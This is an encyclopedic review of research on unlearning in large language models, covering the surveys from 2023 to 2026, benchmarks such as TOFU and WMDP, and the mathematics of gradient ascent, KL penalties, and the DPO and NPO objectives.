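# Surveys of Large Language Model Unlearning, 2024 and 2025

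## Language model unlearning and the surveys that review it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). What it learns, including grammar, facts and personal details such as phone numbers, is spread over billions of numerical parameters, also called weights. Language model unlearning means changing a trained model, or what surrounds it, so that it stops showing chosen data or knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The term comes from machine unlearning, an older line of research mostly on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into fixed categories. Work on unlearning in language models increased from 2022, and at least nine surveys reviewed it between late 2023 and the end of 2025.

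### Why make a model forget

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Web text contains personal data, and models memorize some of it. Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, start from Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". They note that someone who invokes this right against Google Search sends Google a list of web addresses and the queries that lead to them, and Google removes those results. A language model has no such addresses, so the nearest equivalent would be a list of prompts that draw out the private facts. Because a model samples its answers at random, finding those prompts may not be feasible. Regulators have already acted. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, mention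 the 15 million euro fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned.

Unlearning for copyright calls for a different test than unlearning for privacy. Copyright law protects a work's wording but not its facts, so a model that answers questions about a novel does not necessarily infringe copyright unless it reproduces passages verbatim. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that an attack that searches for exact text is enough to check copyright compliance. It is not enough for privacy, because a paraphrased medical record still discloses the illness.

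When developers want a model to unlearn hazardous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, they are trying to remove a capability, whatever training data it came from. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Sijia Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of data, which it links to intellectual property, from removing capabilities, which it links to safety. Its opening illustration shows Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, answering a question from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The model gives a harmful answer about contaminating a crop with bacteria before unlearning, and a harmless, irrelevant one afterwards.

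Developers also want to get rid of toxic and biased output. They already have reinforcement learning from human feedback for this, which trains models by rewarding answers people prefer. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, argued that unlearning should be cheaper because it needs only examples of what the model should stop doing, not good answers for it to copy, which are expensive to write.

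### Why not simply retrain

The clean remedy is to delete the offending data and retrain the model from scratch. For a model with billions of parameters, this is too expensive to do even occasionally, and deletion requests keep coming for as long as the model is in use.

Besides cost, access to the training data is a problem. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues observe that a company building a service on Llama 2, whose weights Meta released, never had Meta's pretraining data. The law may still require that company to honour a deletion request. It is also often unclear which documents to delete. A model learns about Harry Potter from the books, but also from blog posts and news articles about them.

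Researchers on classifiers had found a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes the best-known version, SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their outputs. A deletion request then requires retraining only the models whose shards contain the deleted data. However, the developer has to choose this arrangement before training and store many partial models. Lizzo and Heck judge it rarely practical for modern language models, and it can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

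### What counts as having forgotten

Four terms recur in all of this work. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge or behavior that unlearning should remove or suppress. The retain set contains examples that researchers use to check or protect what the model should keep. The retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set, is the ideal result. Utility is how well the unlearned model performs on everything outside the forget set.

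Blanco-Justicia and colleagues use these ideas to define how strong a claim of forgetting can be. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for one), so a training algorithm $A$ that runs twice on the same data $D$ yields two slightly different models. The right object to compare is therefore the probability distribution $P$ over the models that could result. Let $D_f$ be the forget set and let $F$ be the procedure that takes the trained model and the forget set and returns an unlearned model. Forgetting is exact if

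$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(P(F(D_f, A(D))),\; P(A(D \setminus D_f))\big) = 0,$$

where $\mathrm{Dist}$ is some measure of distance between distributions and $D \setminus D_f$ is the training data without the forget set. Retraining satisfies this trivially. Forgetting is approximate if the distance stays below a threshold $t$ instead of being zero. One version, borrowed from the mathematics of differential privacy, demands that for any single deleted example, unlearning and retraining yield a given model with probabilities whose ratio lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two probabilities may differ by about ten percent.

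Most methods for language models meet neither definition. Their developers rely on tests and offer no proof, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list such methods separately as forgetting without guarantees. Sijia Liu and colleagues, like much of the field, apply "approximate unlearning" to nearly any method that takes less computation than retraining, whether or not anyone has bounded the distance between the resulting model and a retrained one. In papers on language models, the phrase usually has this looser meaning.

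Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the retrained model generally does not exist for a large language model, and nobody is going to build it. They instead define the goal as a model that stops memorizing the content of the forget set and preserves all other content. This goal is easier to work with, but researchers have to decide for themselves what a good answer looks like when a user asks about a deleted person. The retrained model would settle this, since the right answer is whatever a model that never read about that person would say.

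In *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, Zheyuan Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) go further and redefine the forget set as a set of unwanted outputs, whatever prompt leads to them. They score an unlearned model on accuracy, generalizability and locality. Accuracy is the share of unwanted outputs from the training data that no prompt can elicit, so a high value means successful forgetting. Generalizability is the same share for unwanted outputs that were not in the training data. Locality is the share of retain examples on which the unlearned model gives the same output as the original model, right or wrong. An experimenter can try only a finite number of prompts, and an untried one may still elicit an unwanted output, so any measured accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy as they define it.

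The boundary between the two sets is also hard to define, because facts imply one another. A model that has lost everything about an author may reasonably have lost something about the author's books. Sijia Liu and colleagues complain that earlier work rarely specified this boundary.

### The common objective

Most methods that change the weights do it by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Sijia Liu and colleagues give the usual formulation:

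$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\,[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\,[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt, $D_r$ for the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over a set. The prediction loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a response. A response with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

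The left-hand term is the forget loss. Lowering it makes the model more likely to give $y_f$, the response the developer wants on forget-set prompts after unlearning. The developer has to choose this response, and one option is a refusal such as "I don't know". Eldan and Russinovich, who tried to make a model forget Harry Potter, used generic substitutes instead, replacing "Quidditch" with "Skyball". Sijia Liu and colleagues object that this blurs the line between a legitimate answer and a hallucination (a confident falsehood). Refusals also have a drawback, since a model that learns to refuse too broadly annoys its users.

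A developer can also use gradient ascent, the simplest of the methods, which pushes the model away from the original text without naming a target. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective as $-L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$. $L_f$ is the model's prediction error on the original forget-set text, so minimizing $-L_f$ increases that error.

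The right-hand term is the retain loss, the ordinary training loss on text the model should still handle well. It is included because fine-tuning on the forget set alone tends to damage unrelated abilities. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. A larger $\lambda$ better protects the model's utility but may leave more of the unwanted knowledge in place. When the developer has no retain set, $\lambda = 0$ and the term disappears. Some methods add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The retain loss directly protects only what the retain set samples, and no retain set covers everything a language model can do, so two teams can run the same method with different retain data and report quite different damage.

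This formula does not cover methods that filter prompts or adjust outputs without changing the model's weights, though their designers judge them by the same two standards, forgetting and utility.

### Two experimental settings

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways of running an unlearning experiment, and what we can conclude from a result depends largely on which one the researchers used.

In the fine-tuning-then-unlearning setting, researchers teach a pretrained model new information and then try to remove it. They usually use TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. Because these authors do not exist, they cannot have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Researchers fine-tune the model on all the profiles, then choose some authors as the forget set and keep the rest as the retain set. After applying the unlearning method, they ask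 the model about both groups, and also about real authors and general facts to check whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge. Approximating a model retrained without the forget set takes little compute, because researchers only need to fine-tune the same pretrained model on the retained authors. They then compare the unlearned model with this one.

In the direct-unlearning setting, researchers try to remove knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining from an unknown number of documents. WMDP uses this setting, as does RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. The forget and retain sets come from samples of pretraining text or from public sources such as Wikipedia, and only approximate the text the model was trained on. Because there is no retrained model for comparison, researchers can show that the model answers fewer hazardous questions and still does well on general ones,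 but not that it resembles a model that never learned the material.

This setting is closer to what regulators and safety teams care about. Experiments with invented authors are better controlled, but they test knowledge from a few thousand examples that the model saw recently in one uniform format. A method that removes this knowledge may not remove knowledge that appeared in thousands of documents. The two settings are not always clearly separated. Li and colleagues group the Harry Potter benchmark with TOFU, which is an awkward fit because the model's knowledge of Harry Potter came from books, blogs and newspapers.

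### The surveys

Si and colleagues wrote the forerunner of these surveys in November 2023 and claimed to introduce the concept of knowledge unlearning for language models. Their overview table lists nine methods and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Much of the paper explains why older unlearning techniques did not carry over to language models. Those techniques mostly assumed a classifier, whereas a language model writes open-ended text. Also, the companies that sell the largest models let customers send prompts but do not give them the weights.

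Sijia Liu and colleagues followed with a review in February 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version a year later. The fourteen authors came from universities, IBM and ByteDance. They also argued that researchers were vague about what they wanted to remove from models and trusted non-adversarial tests too much.

Two more surveys appeared in April 2024. Yi Xu's short *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* covers both classifiers and language models, and it groups language model methods into the same three kinds as Si and colleagues. The other, by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Spain and Huawei in Finland, is 57 pages long before the references and details the legal motives and formal definitions that most other surveys treat briefly. In July, Zheyuan Liu and colleagues published a survey that also covers image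 generators and models that handle text and images together.

The 2025 surveys covered far more work. Li and colleagues released a survey early in the year and revised it in May. The first version listed Geng as first author, so some bibliographies cite the work as "Geng et al." In June Ren and colleagues published *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (SoK is short for "systematization of knowledge"), which focuses on whether a method removes knowledge or merely suppresses it. In October Qiu and colleagues reviewed the largest collection of work, grouping methods by when they intervene in a model's life.

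| Survey | Date | Scope | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | November 2023 | Language models | 9 methods in 3 classes |
| Sijia Liu and colleagues | February 2024; journal version February 2025 | Language models; review and position paper | 21 table entries in the late-2024 version |
| Yi Xu | April 2024 | Classifiers and language models | 3 kinds of language model method |
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | April 2024 | Language models, with law and definitions | 13 kinds of method in 4 families |
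| Zheyuan Liu and colleagues | July 2024 | Image, language and multimodal models | 2 broad categories |
| Li and colleagues | Early 2025; revised May 2025 | Language models, some multimodal work | 10 method classes, 7 kinds of adversarial test |
| Ren and colleagues | June 2025 | Language models; removal against suppression | Methods, evaluation and legal background |
| Qiu and colleagues | October 2025 | Generative language models | Over 180 papers, 18 benchmarks |

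These sizes are not directly comparable, because nine is the number of individual methods, ten is the number of classes, and the 180 papers covered by Qiu and colleagues go back to 2021 and include work on evaluation. The literature clearly grew a great deal in those two years, but by much less than a factor of twenty.

The surveys also give unreliable accounts of one another. Sijia Liu and colleagues called theirs the first comprehensive, in-depth review, but more than a year later Li and colleagues wrote that no comprehensive survey existed. Li and colleagues' comparison table omits the survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues and dates the one by Sijia Liu and colleagues to June 2024, four months late. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call the survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues the first comprehensive one. They also cite a 2025 survey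 by Le-Khac and Truong that frames unlearning around effectiveness, efficiency, utility and robustness.

Three later surveys had appeared by September 2026. Lizzo and Heck published a general survey in January, and the cyber defence survey by Shankar and colleagues followed in July. The September survey by Xu and colleagues covers work up to 25 August 2026 and also considers unlearning in the document stores, memories and agents that now surround a model.

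## Gradient ascent and its variants

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights so that the next token of each training text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent applies the same procedure to the forget set with the sign reversed. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought it to language models. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace the idea to older work on classifiers and put it at the core of the methods that aim to remove knowledge from the weights. The loss is

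$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. It is the negated prediction loss that appeared as $-L_f$ in the common objective.

One of TOFU's questions asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer ends with "Historical Fiction". In one update, the training software feeds the model the question and the true answer together and records, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose the model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. The software then computes the gradient, which shows for each weight how a small change would alter the loss. Training would move the weights against the gradient. Gradient ascent moves them along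 it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(y \mid x;\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After the update, "Historical" has a probability slightly below 0.9. The update also lowers the probability of every other token in the answer, including "writes" and "in", which have nothing to do with Carmen Montenegro.

### The first results

Jang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They took 32 passages at a time, each 200 tokens long, from a public collection of training passages that attackers can extract fairly easily. They measured memorization in two ways. For extraction likelihood, they prompted the model with openings of every length of each passage and counted how many ten-token runs in its continuation also occurred in the real continuation.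 For memorization accuracy, they counted how often the model's top guess for the next token was correct. They stopped the ascent once both measures fell below the model's average on text it had never seen.

| GPT-Neo size | Extraction likelihood (%) | Accuracy on nine benchmarks (%) | Dialogue score (F1) | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.8 → 577.6 |
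| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 15.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.4 → 17.9 |

Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models forget with little or no loss of ability, and the two larger models' scores on the nine benchmarks support this. But perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose more than thirtyfold for the smallest model, even though that model lost only 3.5 points on the benchmarks. Even the largest model became noticeably worse at predicting text. Jang and colleagues reported perplexity only in an appendix because they thought it might not be suitable for evaluating unlearning. Picking the right answer from a short list is also a much easier task than writing a reply.

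Trying to forget 128 passages at once made models of every size perform worse, and in one run the largest model's benchmark average fell from 52.3 to 34.8. Forgetting the same passages in four successive groups of 32 avoided nearly all of the damage. The kind of text also mattered. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, forgetting emails lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, while forgetting patent backgrounds lowered them by 4.5.

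Jang and colleagues took the result with four groups as a sign that developers could keep unlearning data as requests arrive, but later evidence goes against this. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports ten successive rounds of unlearning on Llama 3.1. Under gradient ascent, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing would score 0.25, fell from 0.58 after the first round to 0.31 by the fifth.

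### Why gradient ascent runs away

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the target token has probability $p$, its loss is $-\ln p$, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the target's score is $-(1-p)$. Ordinary training therefore pushes the score up in proportion to $1-p$, which shrinks toward zero as the model learns the token. Gradient ascent pushes the score down in proportion to the same quantity, which grows as the model forgets the token.

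| Probability of the target token | Loss | Downward push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

Suppose each step lowers the target's score by exactly this amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. Starting from 0.9, the probability takes eleven steps to fall to about a half, but only six more to fall below one percent. From then on, each step divides it by about 2.7. After thirty steps, the probability is around two in a hundred million, and the loss is about 18 and still rising by about one per step. The loss never reaches a maximum, because $-\ln p$ has no upper limit.

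A model retrained without the forget data would have a much lower loss than this. Even if it had never seen Carmen Montenegro's name, it would still give "Historical Fiction" a fair probability, because the genre is common. The right loss after forgetting is therefore moderate and differs from token to token, and the gradient-ascent objective does not specify it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, gave the name catastrophic collapse to the damage gradient ascent can do to a model. They ran gradient ascent alone for ten epochs (passes through the forget set) on the TOFU task of forgetting 5 percent of the authors. The model's utility quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. On the forget set, it very briefly became more like the retrained model, then less. They attribute this to the model passing near the retrained model early on and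 continuing past it. In a simple classifier, they showed that the gradient stays the same size even for examples the model has already unlearned, so the model can keep drifting at a steady speed for as long as training lasts.

The gibberish has a related cause. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that gradient ascent can lower a token's probability either by reducing its score or by raising the scores of competing tokens. The loss does not distinguish between the two. The gradient raises each competing token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable one gets the largest increase, whether or not it makes sense. These updates change weights that the model also uses for everything else.

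The same steps also do not strictly undo training, because what a model learns from a passage depends on its weights at the time, and later learning builds on it. Shankar and colleagues stress this dependence on the training path and cite a proof that gradient ascent systematically fails to forget in networks with more parameters than they need.

The stopping point is therefore decisive. Jang and colleagues had an explicit stopping rule, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) likewise describes gradient ascent as often effective on small datasets when developers limit it to a few epochs. Developers usually have no such rule. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) observe that developers either fix the number of epochs in advance or save several intermediate models and test them afterwards, which adds storage and computation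 to a method whose appeal is that it needs few resources.

### Two repairs

Researchers first tried to preserve the model's other abilities by using a retain set. The simplest method, gradient difference, adds the retain loss from the common objective to the gradient-ascent loss.

The alternative is to hold the model to its own earlier behavior. The developer keeps a copy of the original model, runs both models on retained text, and penalizes the difference between their predictions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single position in the text it is

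$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{original}}\,\|\,P_{\text{current}}) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{original}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{original}}(v)}{P_{\text{current}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the original gave two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the current model gives each 0.5, it is about 0.08. The training loss looks only at the correct next token, whereas the KL penalty covers the whole distribution. It therefore also preserves the original model's doubts and mistakes.

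The order of the two models matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The TOFU paper puts the original model first, so the penalty is largest when the current model gives low probability to a token that was likely under the original. The survey by Ren and colleagues puts the current model first, so the penalty is largest when the current model gives high probability to a token that was very unlikely under the original. Both versions discourage drift, but implementing the survey's formula will not reproduce the TOFU baseline.

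Neither repair gives the total loss a lower bound. The retain term can't go below zero, but the gradient-ascent term can decrease without limit, so the optimizer can always lower the total loss by making the forget-set text less likely. The retain term penalizes some ways of doing this.

### TOFU and its baselines

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, the benchmark on which most later papers tested these methods. They used GPT-4 to write its biographies of invented authors. A generic prompt at first produced authors mostly born in the 1970s, with book titles full of "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". So they fixed details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from real titles.

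They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 200 authors. This raised the overlap between Llama's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98. The three tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data.

Model utility, one of TOFU's two scores, covers questions about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. For each group, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's own answer and the correct one, and a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model gives to wrong and right answers. They combine the nine numbers with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one of them is very low. If eight were 0.8 and the ninth 0.01, the ordinary average would be 0.71 and the harmonic mean 0.08.

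Forget quality relies on the truth ratio as well. GPT-4 rewrote each correct answer in other words and produced five wrong answers on the same template, such as "Romance" for Carmen Montenegro's genre. The ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ the reworded correct answer and $\hat a$ each wrong one. The exponents correct for the number of tokens in each answer. A model that knows the author finds the right answer more probable than the wrong ones and gets a low ratio. The rewording matters because a model may lose the exact sentence it saw in training and still know the fact.

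Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget-set question, once for the unlearned model and once for the retrained one. They define forget quality as the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A high p-value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models. For a Llama model before any unlearning, the p-value on the 10 percent task is about $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

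Forget quality depends on the number of questions. With the 40 questions of the 1 percent task, a gap must exceed about 0.30 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, while a gap of 0.10 is enough with the 400 questions of the 10 percent task. A forget quality of 0.2, for example, is therefore a much weaker result on the 1 percent task than on the 10 percent task.

The four baselines were gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with the KL penalty, and training the model to answer "I don't know". Each ran for five epochs. Maini and colleagues show the scores as plotted curves, and the pattern is clear enough:

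| Share of authors to forget | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Never above 0.01 for Llama; below 0.001 for Phi | Roughly stable |
| 5 percent | High for several final models, gradient ascent among them | Severe drops |
| 10 percent | Models that reach high values are unusable | Severe drops |

Phi did not pass 0.05 on the 1 percent task after ten epochs of training. On the larger tasks, models could start to produce gibberish after just two epochs, even with retain data. Asked about an invented author's next career move, a Llama model trained with the KL penalty began plausibly and then repeated the word "running". Gradient difference did better than plain gradient ascent, but it still damaged answers outside the forget set. When Llama forgot 5 percent of the authors, its answers about the retained authors became much worse, its answers about real authors declined less,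 and its answers about world facts hardly declined at all.

The high forget-quality scores on the larger tasks may be misleading. A model that produces nonsense assigns equally low probability to right and wrong answers, which can give it the same truth ratios as a model that was never trained on the author. A TOFU forget-quality score reported alone may therefore come from a broken model. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the utility score to identify such models.

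They also limited every method's computation in proportion to the size of the forget set. Gradient difference used one retain example for each forget example, so on the 1 percent task it used at most 40 of the 3,960 retained question-and-answer pairs in each epoch. The limit is realistic for a company facing one deletion request after another, but it leaves few examples for the retain loss.

Maini and colleagues concluded that none of the baselines achieved effective unlearning. Ren and colleagues nevertheless cite their paper, TOFU, as evidence that gradient ascent has performed strongly. That is right in the narrow sense that the unlearned models stop giving the correct answers. But Ren and colleagues also doubt whether the knowledge is gone from the weights, and they warn that gradient ascent is sensitive to its settings and can greatly reduce utility.

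### The variants Ren and colleagues list

Most of the refinements in Ren and colleagues' survey try to reduce this damage. Some deal with conflicts between the two halves of the objective. If $g_r$ is the gradient of the prediction loss on the retain set and $g_f$ the gradient on the forget set, Bu and colleagues scale both to the same length and subtract:

$$g = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} - \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}$$

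A small step against $g$ lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, and neither gradient can dominate the other. But in the hard case, where the text to forget resembles the text to keep, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and $g$ shrinks towards zero. Kim and colleagues instead sort the weights into those that matter for forgetting and those that matter for retention, and update the two groups differently. Zhong and colleagues trace many conflicts to momentum, the optimizer's running average of past gradients, and use a separate optimizer for each loss.

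Second-order methods estimate the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes, as well as the slope itself. An ordinary optimizer uses only the slope, so it can change the weights that retained abilities depend on too much in one step. Exact curvature is impractical to compute for billions of weights, so Jia and colleagues use Sophia, an optimizer that approximates it with little computation.

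The remaining variants apply the loss to only part of the forget set, since a sentence such as "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988" consists mostly of words that nobody needs the model to forget. Barbulescu and colleagues select whole examples that the model has memorized strongly. Wang and colleagues select spans of low-probability tokens, expecting private details to be among them, and Feng and colleagues train a detector to score each token. This spares ordinary language, but if the selector misses a token that reveals the fact, the model retains the fact. The loss on the chosen tokens is still unbounded.

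### What 2025 and 2026 added

The scores from 2022 and 2024 are dated because they come from models of at most 7 billion parameters, which newer ones have long replaced. TOFU remains in use, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models. On Llama 3 models, *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still found that plain gradient ascent destroyed utility within tens of steps. Gradient difference did no better at 8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. It pushed the forgotten answers below the level of a model that had never seen them, and general utility also collapsed.

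Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) explain in *Loss is Not Behavior* why adding a retain loss does not fully fix gradient ascent. They write the objective as the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss. With $\rho = 0$ and enough training, the minimum is the retrained model, so any amount of gradient ascent moves the minimum away from that model. Developers still use gradient ascent because they start from a model that already knows the material and can train on the retain set only briefly.

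For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues calculate how far it moves. With a single forget example, the model's prediction differs from the retrained model's by

$$\frac{\rho k}{1-\rho k}\, e$$

where $e$ is the retrained model's error on that example and $k$ is its leverage, which measures how unlike the retained data it is. Suppose $k = 0.5$. With $\rho = 1$ the gap equals the error, so the unlearned model is wrong by twice as much as the retrained one. With $\rho = 1.8$ it is wrong by ten times as much, and at $\rho = 2$ the objective no longer has a minimum. Collapse can therefore occur even with the retain loss in place, and how soon it arrives depends on the forget set. The formula is exact only for linear models, and for neural networks it holds only as a local approximation. In an experiment with a small network and images of handwritten digits, they tuned several methods to the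 same forget loss, and the resulting models still behaved differently from one another and from the retrained model.

On TOFU, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent has a stronger effect on the targeted data than negative preference optimization (NPO), the bounded loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed to replace it. Much of the later work tries to keep gradient ascent's strength while restraining it. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines the gradient-ascent loss with losses on safe answers, so that the model also has a target to move towards.

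Other researchers drop the unbounded loss. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) replaces the gradient-ascent term in gradient difference with a hinge loss that compares the target token's probability with that of the most probable other token. This loss ranges from 0 to 2, and on TOFU the model keeps most of the utility that gradient difference loses. *BLADE* (2026) trains the model to make uncertain predictions on forget-set text, and the gradient of its loss becomes exactly zero once the predictions are uncertain enough.

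## Preference-style methods

Developers of chat models already have a way to push a model away from an answer. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, record which one people prefer, and fine-tune the model to favor it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without a separate model to score the answers. Instead it compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, let

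$$r(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

be the answer's current probability divided by its original one. Every ratio starts at 1, and a ratio of 0.01 means that the answer has become a hundred times less likely. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred one, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r(y_w) - \beta \log r(y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r(y_l)}{r(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

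where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely or the dispreferred one less likely.

### Refusals as the preferred answer

In unlearning, the forget set supplies the dispreferred answers, and the developer can supply "I don't know" as the preferred one. The DPO version trains the model toward the refusals and away from the true answers. TOFU's simpler refusal baseline replaces the answers in the forget set with refusals and trains on them as usual, without pushing down the true answers. In both methods, the developer chooses what the model should say instead. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) describes this as an advantage over gradient ascent and related methods, which don't specify how far the forgetting should spread or what the model should say afterwards.

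However, the DPO loss can fall a long way while the model is still likely to give the true answer. Suppose a model gives the true answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability one in a million. If training raises the refusal's probability to 0.1 and leaves the true answer's unchanged, $r(y_w)$ rises to 100,000 and $r(y_l)$ stays at 1. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is now almost zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, it has dropped by about 60 percent.

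In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU experiments, models trained with refusals or with DPO tended to say "I don't know" to common-sense questions too.

### Keeping only the dispreferred answer

Zhang and colleagues removed the preferred answer from the loss. Their reason is practical, since a forget set contains answers to avoid and no answers to copy. Setting $r(y_w)$ to 1 in the DPO formula and doubling the result gives negative preference optimization (NPO):

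$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $r$ is the ratio for the forget-set answer. The derivative of $\log(1+r^\beta)$ with respect to $\log r$ is $\beta r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $\log r$ equals the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The factors of $\beta$ cancel, which leaves

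$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight that is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

| Ratio $r$ | Weight with $\beta = 1$ | Weight with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
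| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

The choice of $\beta$ matters more than it appears to from the table, because $r$ is computed over the whole answer, whose probability is the product of its token probabilities. In a 20-token answer, $r$ reaches 0.01 when each token has lost only about a fifth of its probability. With $\beta = 1$, the updates have almost stopped by then, and the model may still produce the answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight does not fall to 0.02 until $r$ is $10^{-20}$, when each token has a tenth of its original probability.

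NPO turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches 0. For small $\beta$, $r^\beta$ is close to $1 + \beta \log r$, so

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r$$

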